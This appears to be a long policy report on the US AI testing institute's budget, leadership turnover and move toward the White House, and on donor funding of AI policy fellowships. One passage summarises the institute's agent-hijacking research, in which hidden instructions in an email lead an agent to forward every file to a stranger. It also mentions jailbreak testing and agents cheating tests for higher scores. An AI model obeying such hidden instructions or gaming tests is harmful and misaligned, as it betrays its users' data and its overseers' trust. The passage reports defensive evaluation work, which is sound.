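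In the same document, the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping $663 million of one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Quantum science and biotechnology would also lose money. AI is the only research area at NIST for which the administration proposed new spending, so it is hard to argue that it simply wanted the AI institute to decline.

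A budget request doesn't guarantee funding, however. The 2027 financial year began in October 2026, and in November ABC News still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million. Even money that Congress has approved can arrive late. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed NIST's 2026 spending plan as still under review by the executive branch on 27 March, almost six months into the year it covered. With funding this uncertain, a manager can't easily promise a job to a researcher who has another offer.

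### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He held the post for four days, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Accounts differ on who removed Burns and why. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign on the White House's instructions after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's account explains the timing much better, because departments rarely change direction within a week of choosing a director.

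The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk". The usual remedy for a conflict of interest like Burns's is to make the person sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. There is a reasonable case for going further and not putting a recent employee of one AI company in charge of testing all of them, especially while the government is fighting that company in court. But Burns's work history was on his public LinkedIn profile, so somebody could have raised the problem before he took the job.

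The institute lost a director in the episode, and it may have lost potential recruits too. People gain frontier AI experience mainly at a handful of companies, any of which could fall out with a president. A researcher thinking of leaving one for a government post now has to consider that a dispute they have no part in could end the job in its first week. In Britain, by contrast, people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filled most of the senior technical posts.

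Chris Fall replaced Burns before the end of April. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. A Commerce spokesman said he brought "the scientific leadership needed" to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models. Unlike Burns, Fall knew how to run a federal science programme, but his career had given him less contact with the people who build frontier models, whom the institute needed to recruit.

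Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed it on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had begun several weeks earlier. Axios does not quote Fall. The department's April announcement called him "the next Director" and did not mention an interim role, though the official's explanation may still be true.

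Press coverage at the time pointed to the institute's shrinking role in big decisions. That month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. According to NDTV, the Commerce Department was among the participants, but the institute was not named. The omission was odd because one of the institute's main jobs is measuring how well models find vulnerabilities. The institute could still have helped through Commerce, its parent department, and nothing published shows that the omission made Fall leave. Fall also left while the White House had no AI adviser, because David Sacks had left that role in March without a successor.

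Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of the institute. Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean at Purdue University, had been sworn in at NIST three weeks earlier, on 30 June. NIST has the equivalent of about 2,500 full-time staff and faced a proposal to halve its budget, so he could give the institute only part of his attention. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, 16 weeks after Raman took over.

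### What the staff produced

The institute's main asset is its access to models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by March 2026 it had agreements with three frontier companies, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee. The agreements give staff privileged access to models before and after release. The companies also waive their terms of service, so testers can "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules) without breaking a contract. The institute and the companies share results in confidence. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

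The institute did some of its most useful work on "agent hijacking", in which an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. For example, an email can trick an agent into forwarding every file to a stranger. In experiments published in January 2025, staff devised new attacks against an agent built on a Claude model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, so a company relying on the old tests would have underestimated the risk.

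For a more realistic test, staff then built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of believable files. They also built a system that searches for attacks automatically. It tries many variations, alters the ones that work best and tries again, so staff can measure how much effort it takes to break each model. Based on this work, NIST reported that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts, and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

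After the renaming, comparing American and Chinese AI became a large part of the institute's public work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The result suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, so a sceptical reader might discount it. Outsiders could check the result by repeating the tests, but only if the institute publishes its methods.

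The institute also chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, whose other members are the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The arrangement makes sense because weapons laboratories know which facts about a pathogen or a warhead are dangerous, and the institute can test whether a model will reveal them. It also works with outside testers such as METR and RAND, and with more than 290 organisations through a consortium.

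NIST also publishes guidance. By March 2026 the institute had released draft guidelines on running automated evaluations that others could reproduce, and research on how agents cheat in tests to get higher scores. A request for advice on the security of AI agents had drawn about 400 submissions. This work gets little press coverage, but companies and foreign governments can use it without asking the US government.

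The clearest sign that the staff's testing could affect a decision came in mid-2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because they could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in presenting the tests this way, and the department may have lifted the controls for other reasons. Still, the department would have found it much harder to judge the safeguards without its own staff who knew how to attack them.

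### Closer to the White House

By 30 September 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force. The new name came with no published change in the institute's legal powers.

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials, whom it did not name, to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to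 where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the institute still answered to the director of NIST. An employee with an unwelcome test result might reasonably wonder whether to take it to the White House or to Raman, who was both the head of NIST and the institute's acting director.

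The institute had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. Security, confidentiality and slow approvals do not easily explain a complete halt, especially when the administration had asked Congress in April for $5 million partly to publish more evaluations. They could still be innocent reasons to withhold or delay some reports, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks may help attackers, the agreements with companies require some confidentiality, and an institute without a permanent director may be slow to approve anything.

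Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies, or use findings for political ends. The institute is vulnerable to pressure because no law establishes it, it has no permanent director, and its staff know that the White House reportedly removed a director over his former employer. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

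Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The prominence argument is quite strong. The institute was missing from Gold Eagle before the move, and its test results can't protect anyone if no decision-maker reads them. Three officials working beside Kratsios and Cairncross may be able to explain a worrying result on the day it arrives.

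The argument about money is weaker. Kratsios's office has 33 full-time posts and a budget of about $8 million, which is smaller than the institute's, so it cannot pay for the institute. Congress decides the institute's funding, and the administration had already asked for $27 million months before the move. White House support might help that request pass, but members of Congress who can't see any reports may be less willing to fund them.

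Judging by the British institute, the two aims seem compatible. Its directors still sent Burnham their blunt letter in November after it moved to the Cabinet Office. But they had a large staff and worked for a prime minister who wanted to use the warning. If the American institute resumed publishing, outsiders could compare its reports with those from the British institute and independent testers, and the new reporting line would be much less worrying.

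### Giving the institute a law of its own

Congress has never passed a law setting out what the institute must do, so a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or remove its staff without a vote. Representative Obernolte has called for making it a permanent part of NIST. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), devotes a section to the institute.

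Support for a statute governing the institute crosses party lines, though for different reasons. Mahmood's think tank, which is close to the administration, wants one partly so that a future Democratic president can't impose diversity programmes on the institute. Someone worried about the present White House might want the same statute to protect the staff from it. A law could set the institute's duties, require it to publish its methods and specify who may overrule its findings, but a president could still choose a weak director, and the law alone would not persuade good people to apply.

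### Closed to applicants

In December 2025 the institute was recruiting widely. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity and biology to get in touch, and offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, and in April NIST asked Congress for the 34 new AI positions.

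Public hiring had stopped by the end of September. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, covering agent security, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier models, and partnerships, and lists each as not hiring. The page gives no reason. The lack of a permanent director, the uncertain 2027 budget and the planned move of senior staff would each be reason enough for a manager to delay hiring.

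The freeze is a problem for the talent pipelines as well as for the institute. Horizon and similar programmes train people for this kind of work, and the institute is one of the few American offices where a specialist can test unreleased models for the government. The institute may still take people paid by others, such as fellows and researchers on loan from universities, because according to the page "some forms of engagement" may follow different rules from ordinary employment. If so, the institute would depend more on outside funders when its independence is already in question.

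The terms have also become less flexible. In December the institute offered flexible hours, but the September page requires staff to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office is sensible, because many of the people the institute wants already live there. For now, the only way into any of the teams still listed on the page is a research associateship with the real-world use team. The National Academies runs the associateship and takes applications in February and August.

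## Who pays for the pipelines, and the dispute over influence

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes. Private donors fund Horizon, TechCongress and several of the newer fellowships, and critics on the left and the right have asked what those donors get in return. The dispute began with two Politico investigations in 2023. The first, in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) found that five technology companies were helping to pay for six more in the Senate.

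### Horizon's donors

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside about $2.9 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, later gave Horizon $11.8 million.

The Washington Examiner dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023, but the tax return reproduced in the nonprofit database Siviq suggests that Horizon had the money by the end of 2022. Horizon's revenue that year was $11,937,990, which is exactly the gift plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, so in its first year Horizon depended entirely on one circle of donors. It is unclear whether the $2.9 million is part of the $11.8 million, so adding them may count the same money twice.

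American charities report their large donors to the tax authority but usually don't have to publish the names. Foundations and other charities do have to list the grants they make, so much of Horizon's income can be traced through databases such as Grantable.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Largest donors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
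| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | Mostly unclear |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

Good Ventures and the Action Fund account for about 41% of the $29.4 million that Horizon took in over the three years. Their true share may be higher, because the two big donors of 2024 manage "donor-advised funds", accounts whose owners can recommend gifts anonymously. If Moskovitz and Tuna were behind those two gifts and nearly everything Horizon received in 2023, their share would be about 90%. It is probably well below that, because they had already funded Horizon openly and had little obvious reason to start hiding it.

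Grantable also lists $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another manager of donor-advised funds. At least part of that must overlap with money listed elsewhere. The other two gifts already make up all of Horizon's 2022 revenue, and Horizon received only $3.9 million in contributions in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a similar database.

Horizon spent $9.7 million in its first three years, less than Good Ventures gave it at the start. That initial funding could have paid for every fellow up to the end of 2024, with later donations going into the reserve. By then Horizon had net assets of $19.9 million, nearly four years' spending at the 2024 rate, and an organisation with reserves that large can refuse a donor's demands.

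The databases stop at 2024, and Horizon has grown a great deal since. Salaries for a cohort of 35 would cost up to $4 million a year at 2026 rates. Ogar reproduces the advert for the better-paid Rapid Response Fellowship, and it names no donor. Every donor Grantable lists is a foundation or another charity. But Grantable covers only grants that charities report, so it would miss a direct gift from a company, and someone who got rich at an AI company could give through a donor-advised fund.

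### TechCongress, AAAS and the think tanks

TechCongress also started with money from a technology entrepreneur, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. By 2023 it was refusing corporate donations and relying on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. However, Cause IQ lists a $240,000 grant to TechCongress from Horizon, and Good Ventures had provided about three-quarters of Horizon's donations by the end of 2023.

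Horizon also gave about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for fellowships and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that the AAAS money came from "leftover general funds". When Politico asked about Horizon's influence, he and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also fund congressional fellows. This is fair evidence that the practice is common, but neither group is a fully independent comparison, because Horizon had helped fund both.

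The AAAS cohort was the idea of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023 he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late for the coming debate on AI. Mundie then wrote to friends who ran technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together provided about 35% of the cohort's funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including Mundie himself, gave the rest. None of the five companies funded AAAS's much larger regular programme that year.

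The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began with help from Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, Semafor, 2023). IAPS has since grown and has $11.5 million in funding for the two years from April 2025, slightly more per year than Horizon spent in 2024.

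Some think tanks that host Horizon fellows have also received money from Open Philanthropy. RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million in two grants, the first of them before it opened in 2019. Both told Politico that funders do not influence their conclusions. But Horizon's assurance that the host directs a fellow's work means less when the same donor funds both the fellow and the host than when the host is a senator, who answers to voters.

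Britain also has a corporate-funded fellowship, the Open-Source AI Fellowship. In 2025 Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million to place AI experts in a government software team for 12 months, according to *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (Horton, 2025). The fellows build tools for civil servants and don't advise on regulation, so Meta has less to gain than a company that funds a Senate aide. But a fellowship named for open-source AI may still help Meta, which was promoting its own open models at the time.

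### Ties to the AI companies

Open Philanthropy had close links to the companies that AI laws would regulate. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Anthropic's president was married to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Helen Toner, one of three voting members of Horizon's first board, was also on OpenAI's board.

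Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that the industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws that govern the industry. He thinks fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or draft bills or brief members of Congress on subjects where those funders could gain.

Levine replied that it was "misguided" to think money motivated Open Philanthropy or its funders. He said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

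The dispute centred on a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to require licences for companies working on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and help smaller rivals. Experience in other industries supports Raji's worry, since large firms often find it easier to comply with complicated rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

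Open Philanthropy's staff had worried about AI catastrophe for years, and they knew the people at OpenAI and Anthropic partly because those people shared the worry, so greed is a poor explanation for its support of the fellowships. A donor with sincere beliefs can still have a great deal of influence. But applying Stretton's rule to sincere donors would extend it to almost any donor with a cause. A strict reading would seem to bar POGO's own congressional fellows from working on government oversight.

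Blumenthal's office would not say whether his Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, was helping with the licensing plan. Whether the fellow still held a stake in OpenAI or expected to return there is the important question, and it is more specific than any question about Moskovitz's investments.

Stretton's objection is strongest against the AAAS cohort, because the companies funding it stood to gain or lose directly. He asked how people would feel if Bank of America and Chase paid for staff on the committee that oversees banks. Nvidia did something quite similar when it helped fund the cohort, which placed a fellow with the Senate Banking Committee. That committee has authority over export controls, and selling advanced chips to China was worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. There is no public evidence that the fellow worked on chips.

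AAAS chose the fellows, and Julia MacKenzie, its chief program officer, said the companies had no say in selection or placement. Mundie's defence was that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". That is a good reason for Congress to consult engineers at these companies, but not for the companies to help pay the staff who evaluate the advice. AAAS could have avoided the problem by finding the other 35% elsewhere, which for six fellows was probably a few hundred thousand dollars.

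TechCongress has a better argument for outside funding in general. Its founder, Travis Moore, was once a congressional aide who had to advise his boss on a cybersecurity bill he didn't understand. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, and having to do so made him "deeply uncomfortable". An office without a fellow may also have to ask a company for technical advice.

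### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Raji also feared that talk of human extinction would distract legislators from harms AI systems were already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weakened privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might have only one burst of interest in AI before moving on.

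The evidence for influence was mainly about access. Photographs from the closed Senate forum of September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Senators Rounds and Heinrich. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that they would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Politico obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, claimed to have shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, so his email is better evidence about the wider network than about the fellowship.

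The most awkward document for Horizon is Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Horizon later left the passage about shared interests out of its own web page. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, does not steer fellows to particular offices and has fellows who disagree about existential danger.

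The document and the denial can both be true, because inviting people with one interest doesn't mean requiring that interest of everyone. But a fellowship can end up with a narrow range of views without any screening. People who already worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to look for such a programme, and 80,000 Hours, which has long shared that worry, encourages its readers to apply. The Washington Examiner quotes a source close to Horizon who had met many fellows and found a wide range of opinions. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. A published survey of fellows' views would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

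Several host offices also played down the fellows' role. Senator Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor factories and research. Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides. Offices have an obvious reason to play down the fellows' role, but their accounts also fit what is known about how little freedom newcomers get.

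Three years later, the fear that Congress would get only one chance looks mistaken. Congress has returned to AI repeatedly. In June 2026, the draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would still have been the first federal framework for regulating the technology, so licensing had not become law. "Science fiction" also seems a poor description of at least some of the dangers, since governments now routinely test whether models can break into computer networks.

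But Raji was right to worry that present harms might be neglected. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require outside safety audits of large AI developers twice a year while stopping states from passing new AI rules for three years. More than 100 state AI bills became law in 2025, on subjects such as discrimination, deepfakes and data privacy, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). The main push to override the states came from technology companies, though, and there is no sign that Horizon's fellows were involved.

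In Britain the same dispute arose without private fellowships. Politico reported in October 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated the government's work on regulating advanced AI. The government paid those who joined the civil service. Funding salaries with public money instead of donations would remove the conflict of interest, but a government that hires from a small field will still get many people with that field's views.

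### Money that passes through intermediaries

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby setting up a supposedly independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts in Congress. Venkatasubramanian said legislators might be taking advice without knowing who was behind it, because "it's all kind of hidden".

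Horizon's ties to Open Philanthropy were not well hidden in 2023. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship under its own name, and a reporter could find the grants. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy. A separate organisation is also a normal way to keep a donor out of decisions about people, so the arrangement Skaggs saw as a mask is also Horizon's main safeguard against donor influence.

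The criticism is stronger now than when Skaggs made it. More than four-fifths of Horizon's 2024 revenue came through two donor-advised fund managers, so the public can't tell whose money it was. National Philanthropic Trust gave "health" as the purpose of its $7.5 million grant, an odd label for a programme about AI and biotechnology policy. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" come from across the ideological spectrum. It could support that claim by publishing the names of at least those donors who consent. Zwetsloot did not answer in 2023 when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

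### The attack from the right

In 2023 the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's first investigation as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The Washington Examiner, also conservative, argued more fully in 2025 that Horizon's fellows had at times worked on policies that effective altruists favour. It traced Horizon's money to Moskovitz and its leaders to CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, had been on Horizon's advisory board. Politico had called Matheny a luminary of effective altruism.

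The links are real, but the evidence that they affected policy is weak. Besides the case of Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act, the Examiner cites two profiles on Horizon's website. One describes a fellow who supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other a fellow who researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee oversees export controls and the bureau administers them, so a fellow in either office would be likely to work on the subject whatever they or their funder believed.

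Horizon's placements don't look partisan. The Examiner counted more of its congressional fellows in Republican offices than in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also hosted fellows. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who now heads President Trump's science and technology office, as a Horizon board member. However, an organisation seeking influence would have good reason to place people with whichever party held power, so these facts are stronger evidence against a Democratic agenda than against an effective altruist one.

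In 2026 the attack widened to the whole movement when the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, published a report on the donors around effective altruism and Anthropic. Its summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, claims that they have spent $5.9 billion, pledged another $37.8 billion, and given more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. The group also said the network had hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

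These totals show very little about the fellowships. Horizon's total revenue from 2022 to 2024 was about 0.5% of the $5.9 billion, which includes election spending and general grantmaking. The donation figures help explain why a Republican might distrust a programme backed by Moskovitz's money. But they cover rich donors, and a fellow on a House committee may have donated nothing.

Amy Kremer, a Trump ally, also denied the claim that conservatives serve as cover. She leads Humans First, a conservative group that wants AI regulation, and said it had taken nothing from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Kremer said that funding had ended years earlier and that Humans First was already separate when she arrived.

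Similar articles followed in the autumn. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, linked groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. Both articles were mainly about public advocacy rather than placing people in government.

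Some critics have interests of their own. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the New York Post's coverage of the Bull Moose report quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who accused "doomers" of ignoring the risk of losing the AI race. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund financed by AI companies and investors. Both sides therefore have wealthy backers, though that doesn't make Leamer wrong.

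By September 2026 senior officials had joined the criticism of effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026) argues in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. If that was the aim, it doesn't seem to be working, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

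The effective altruist label can still damage careers. Collin Burns was removed from the US institute, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, so applicants have reason to wonder whether a fellowship funded by effective altruists will count against them. This could drive away people who would make the programmes more varied, such as conservatives who have no connection to the movement and don't want one.

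The accusations from the left and right conflict. Critics in 2023 feared that the network would protect the leading AI companies, while critics in 2026 feared that it would hold American AI back. Bull Moose tries to combine the two by treating Anthropic as both a beneficiary of regulation and a source of money for it. That might describe the donors' interests, but showing that the fellowships advanced those interests would require evidence of what individual fellows wrote or advised.

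### Trips paid for by industry

Companies that want to influence congressional staff can lobby them without funding a fellowship. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Horizon spent $4.2 million in total the next year. A fellow has better access than a lobbyist because the fellow works in the office every day, but the companies can reach far more offices.

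They also pay for travel through nonprofits. The Innovative Future Collective, which a Democratic fundraising firm set up in December 2024, has taken House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London to visit companies such as Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Anduril. In London the aides stayed at a five-star hotel in Grosvenor Square. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, an article for the news site Sludge, that 12 of the group's 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists and at least six have lobbied for AI companies.

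In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw, also writing for Sludge, says the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. The trade association praised it and said it looked forward to working with Congress on a law that would override state laws.

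The trip probably did little to shape the draft, because four days is too short to write 269 pages. The organisers may have gained more from getting to know the people who will negotiate the next version. A three-day trip is also easier for an aide to discount than a year of working beside someone. But everyone the aides met in Austin had a commercial interest in the outcome, unlike most fellows.

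Some fellowships combine the two methods. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in two House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. The sponsorship was open, though, so a visitor to either office could find out who funded the fellow far more easily than in an office with a Horizon fellow.

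### Disclosure rules and proposed reforms

Sludge could describe the trips in detail because House and Senate staff must disclose travel that outside groups pay for, such as three days in Austin with Nvidia. No equivalent rule covers House fellows, who can spend a year working on AI policy in a House office without creating a public record.

The Senate requires a report on who pays each fellow, but even a complete report may name only the intermediary. An office appears to meet the requirement if it names Horizon as the sponsor. A reader would then have to search tax databases to find Good Ventures, and could trace much of the 2024 money only as far as National Philanthropic Trust. In the executive branch, the financial disclosures of people on loan from nonprofits cover their own interests but not their employer's donors.

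Skaggs wants "full disclosure" of where fellows come from. The simplest version would have the House copy the Senate's reports, and both chambers put them online and add the sponsor's largest donors and the subjects the fellow works on. Listing the subjects would have settled much of the argument about Senator Banks's fellow. Donors who value their privacy would object to being named, and some might stop giving. Disclosure seems a reasonable condition for putting someone in a legislator's office, since those donors could still give anonymously to a think tank.

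Stretton's proposal to keep fellows off subjects that interest their funders goes much further. It makes sense when the funder is a company with a bill before the committee. But if it also applied to philanthropies with a general interest in AI, it would stop Horizon's AI fellows from doing the work that offices want them for. Congress could instead bar only money from companies that its AI bills would regulate, including money that reaches the fellow through a charity. That rule would have blocked the AAAS cohort's corporate funding but probably would not have affected Horizon or TechCongress.

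TechCongress has voluntarily adopted something like this by refusing corporate money. It also recruits people with a general interest in technology policy, and Travis Moore called it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Recruiting generalists makes it harder for a donor to use the programme to push one issue. This approach would not suit Horizon, which exists to supply specialists, and an office that needs help with model testing may be better off with a specialist.

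The most complete remedy is for Congress to pay for its own experts. An aide to Senator Wyden, whose office hosted an AAAS fellow, told Bordelon that offices were "woefully underfunded" and that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellowships. TechCongress placed 15 specialists in 2026. Congress could employ the same number at Horizon's 2026 salary for an ordinary fellow for about $1.7 million plus benefits.

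## What the placement figures show and leave out

Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. The share calculated from TechCongress's figures is about a quarter. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each organisation counts. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have entered government without a fellowship.

Founders Pledge put the Horizon Institute for Public Service's rate at 100% when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows. Horizon itself claimed "more than 90% of our dozens of alumni" in 2025 and only "a large majority" in a January 2026 job advert. Some decline is normal as more fellows finish and more time passes.

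| Programme and date | Fellows placed | Reported result | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, undated review | More than 50 | 100% of those who had finished | Staying in policy or public service |
| Horizon, 2025 | Not stated | More than 90% | Full-time job in policy or government |
| Horizon, January 2026 | More than 80 | "A large majority" | Staying in policy or public service |
| Horizon, July 2026 | Not stated | Over 90% | Full-time job in policy or government |
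| TechCongress, mid-2025 | 123 | 30 people (24%) | Full-time job in Congress |
| TechCongress, December 2025 | 130 | 35 people (27%) | Full-time job in Congress |

### What each programme counts

TechCongress counts only staff jobs in Congress as conversions. It includes people who move to a different office, as Connor Sandagata did, but not those who join the Commerce Department.

Horizon's figure may not show how many former fellows stayed in policy. In the July 2026 call that Binghamton University circulated, the figure covers former fellows who "have transitioned to full-time roles" after the fellowship. It could therefore include someone who took a think tank job in 2023 and left for an AI company in 2025. A retention rate would give the share still in policy after a fixed period, such as three years.

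The 24% for TechCongress is from mid-2025, when 30 of the 123 fellows it had placed had become full-time congressional staff. This slightly understates the programme's rate, because the 14 fellows of 2025 were still midway through their year. Without them the rate is 30 of 109, or 28%. By December, five of the 14 had staff jobs, and the programme's total was 35 of 130.

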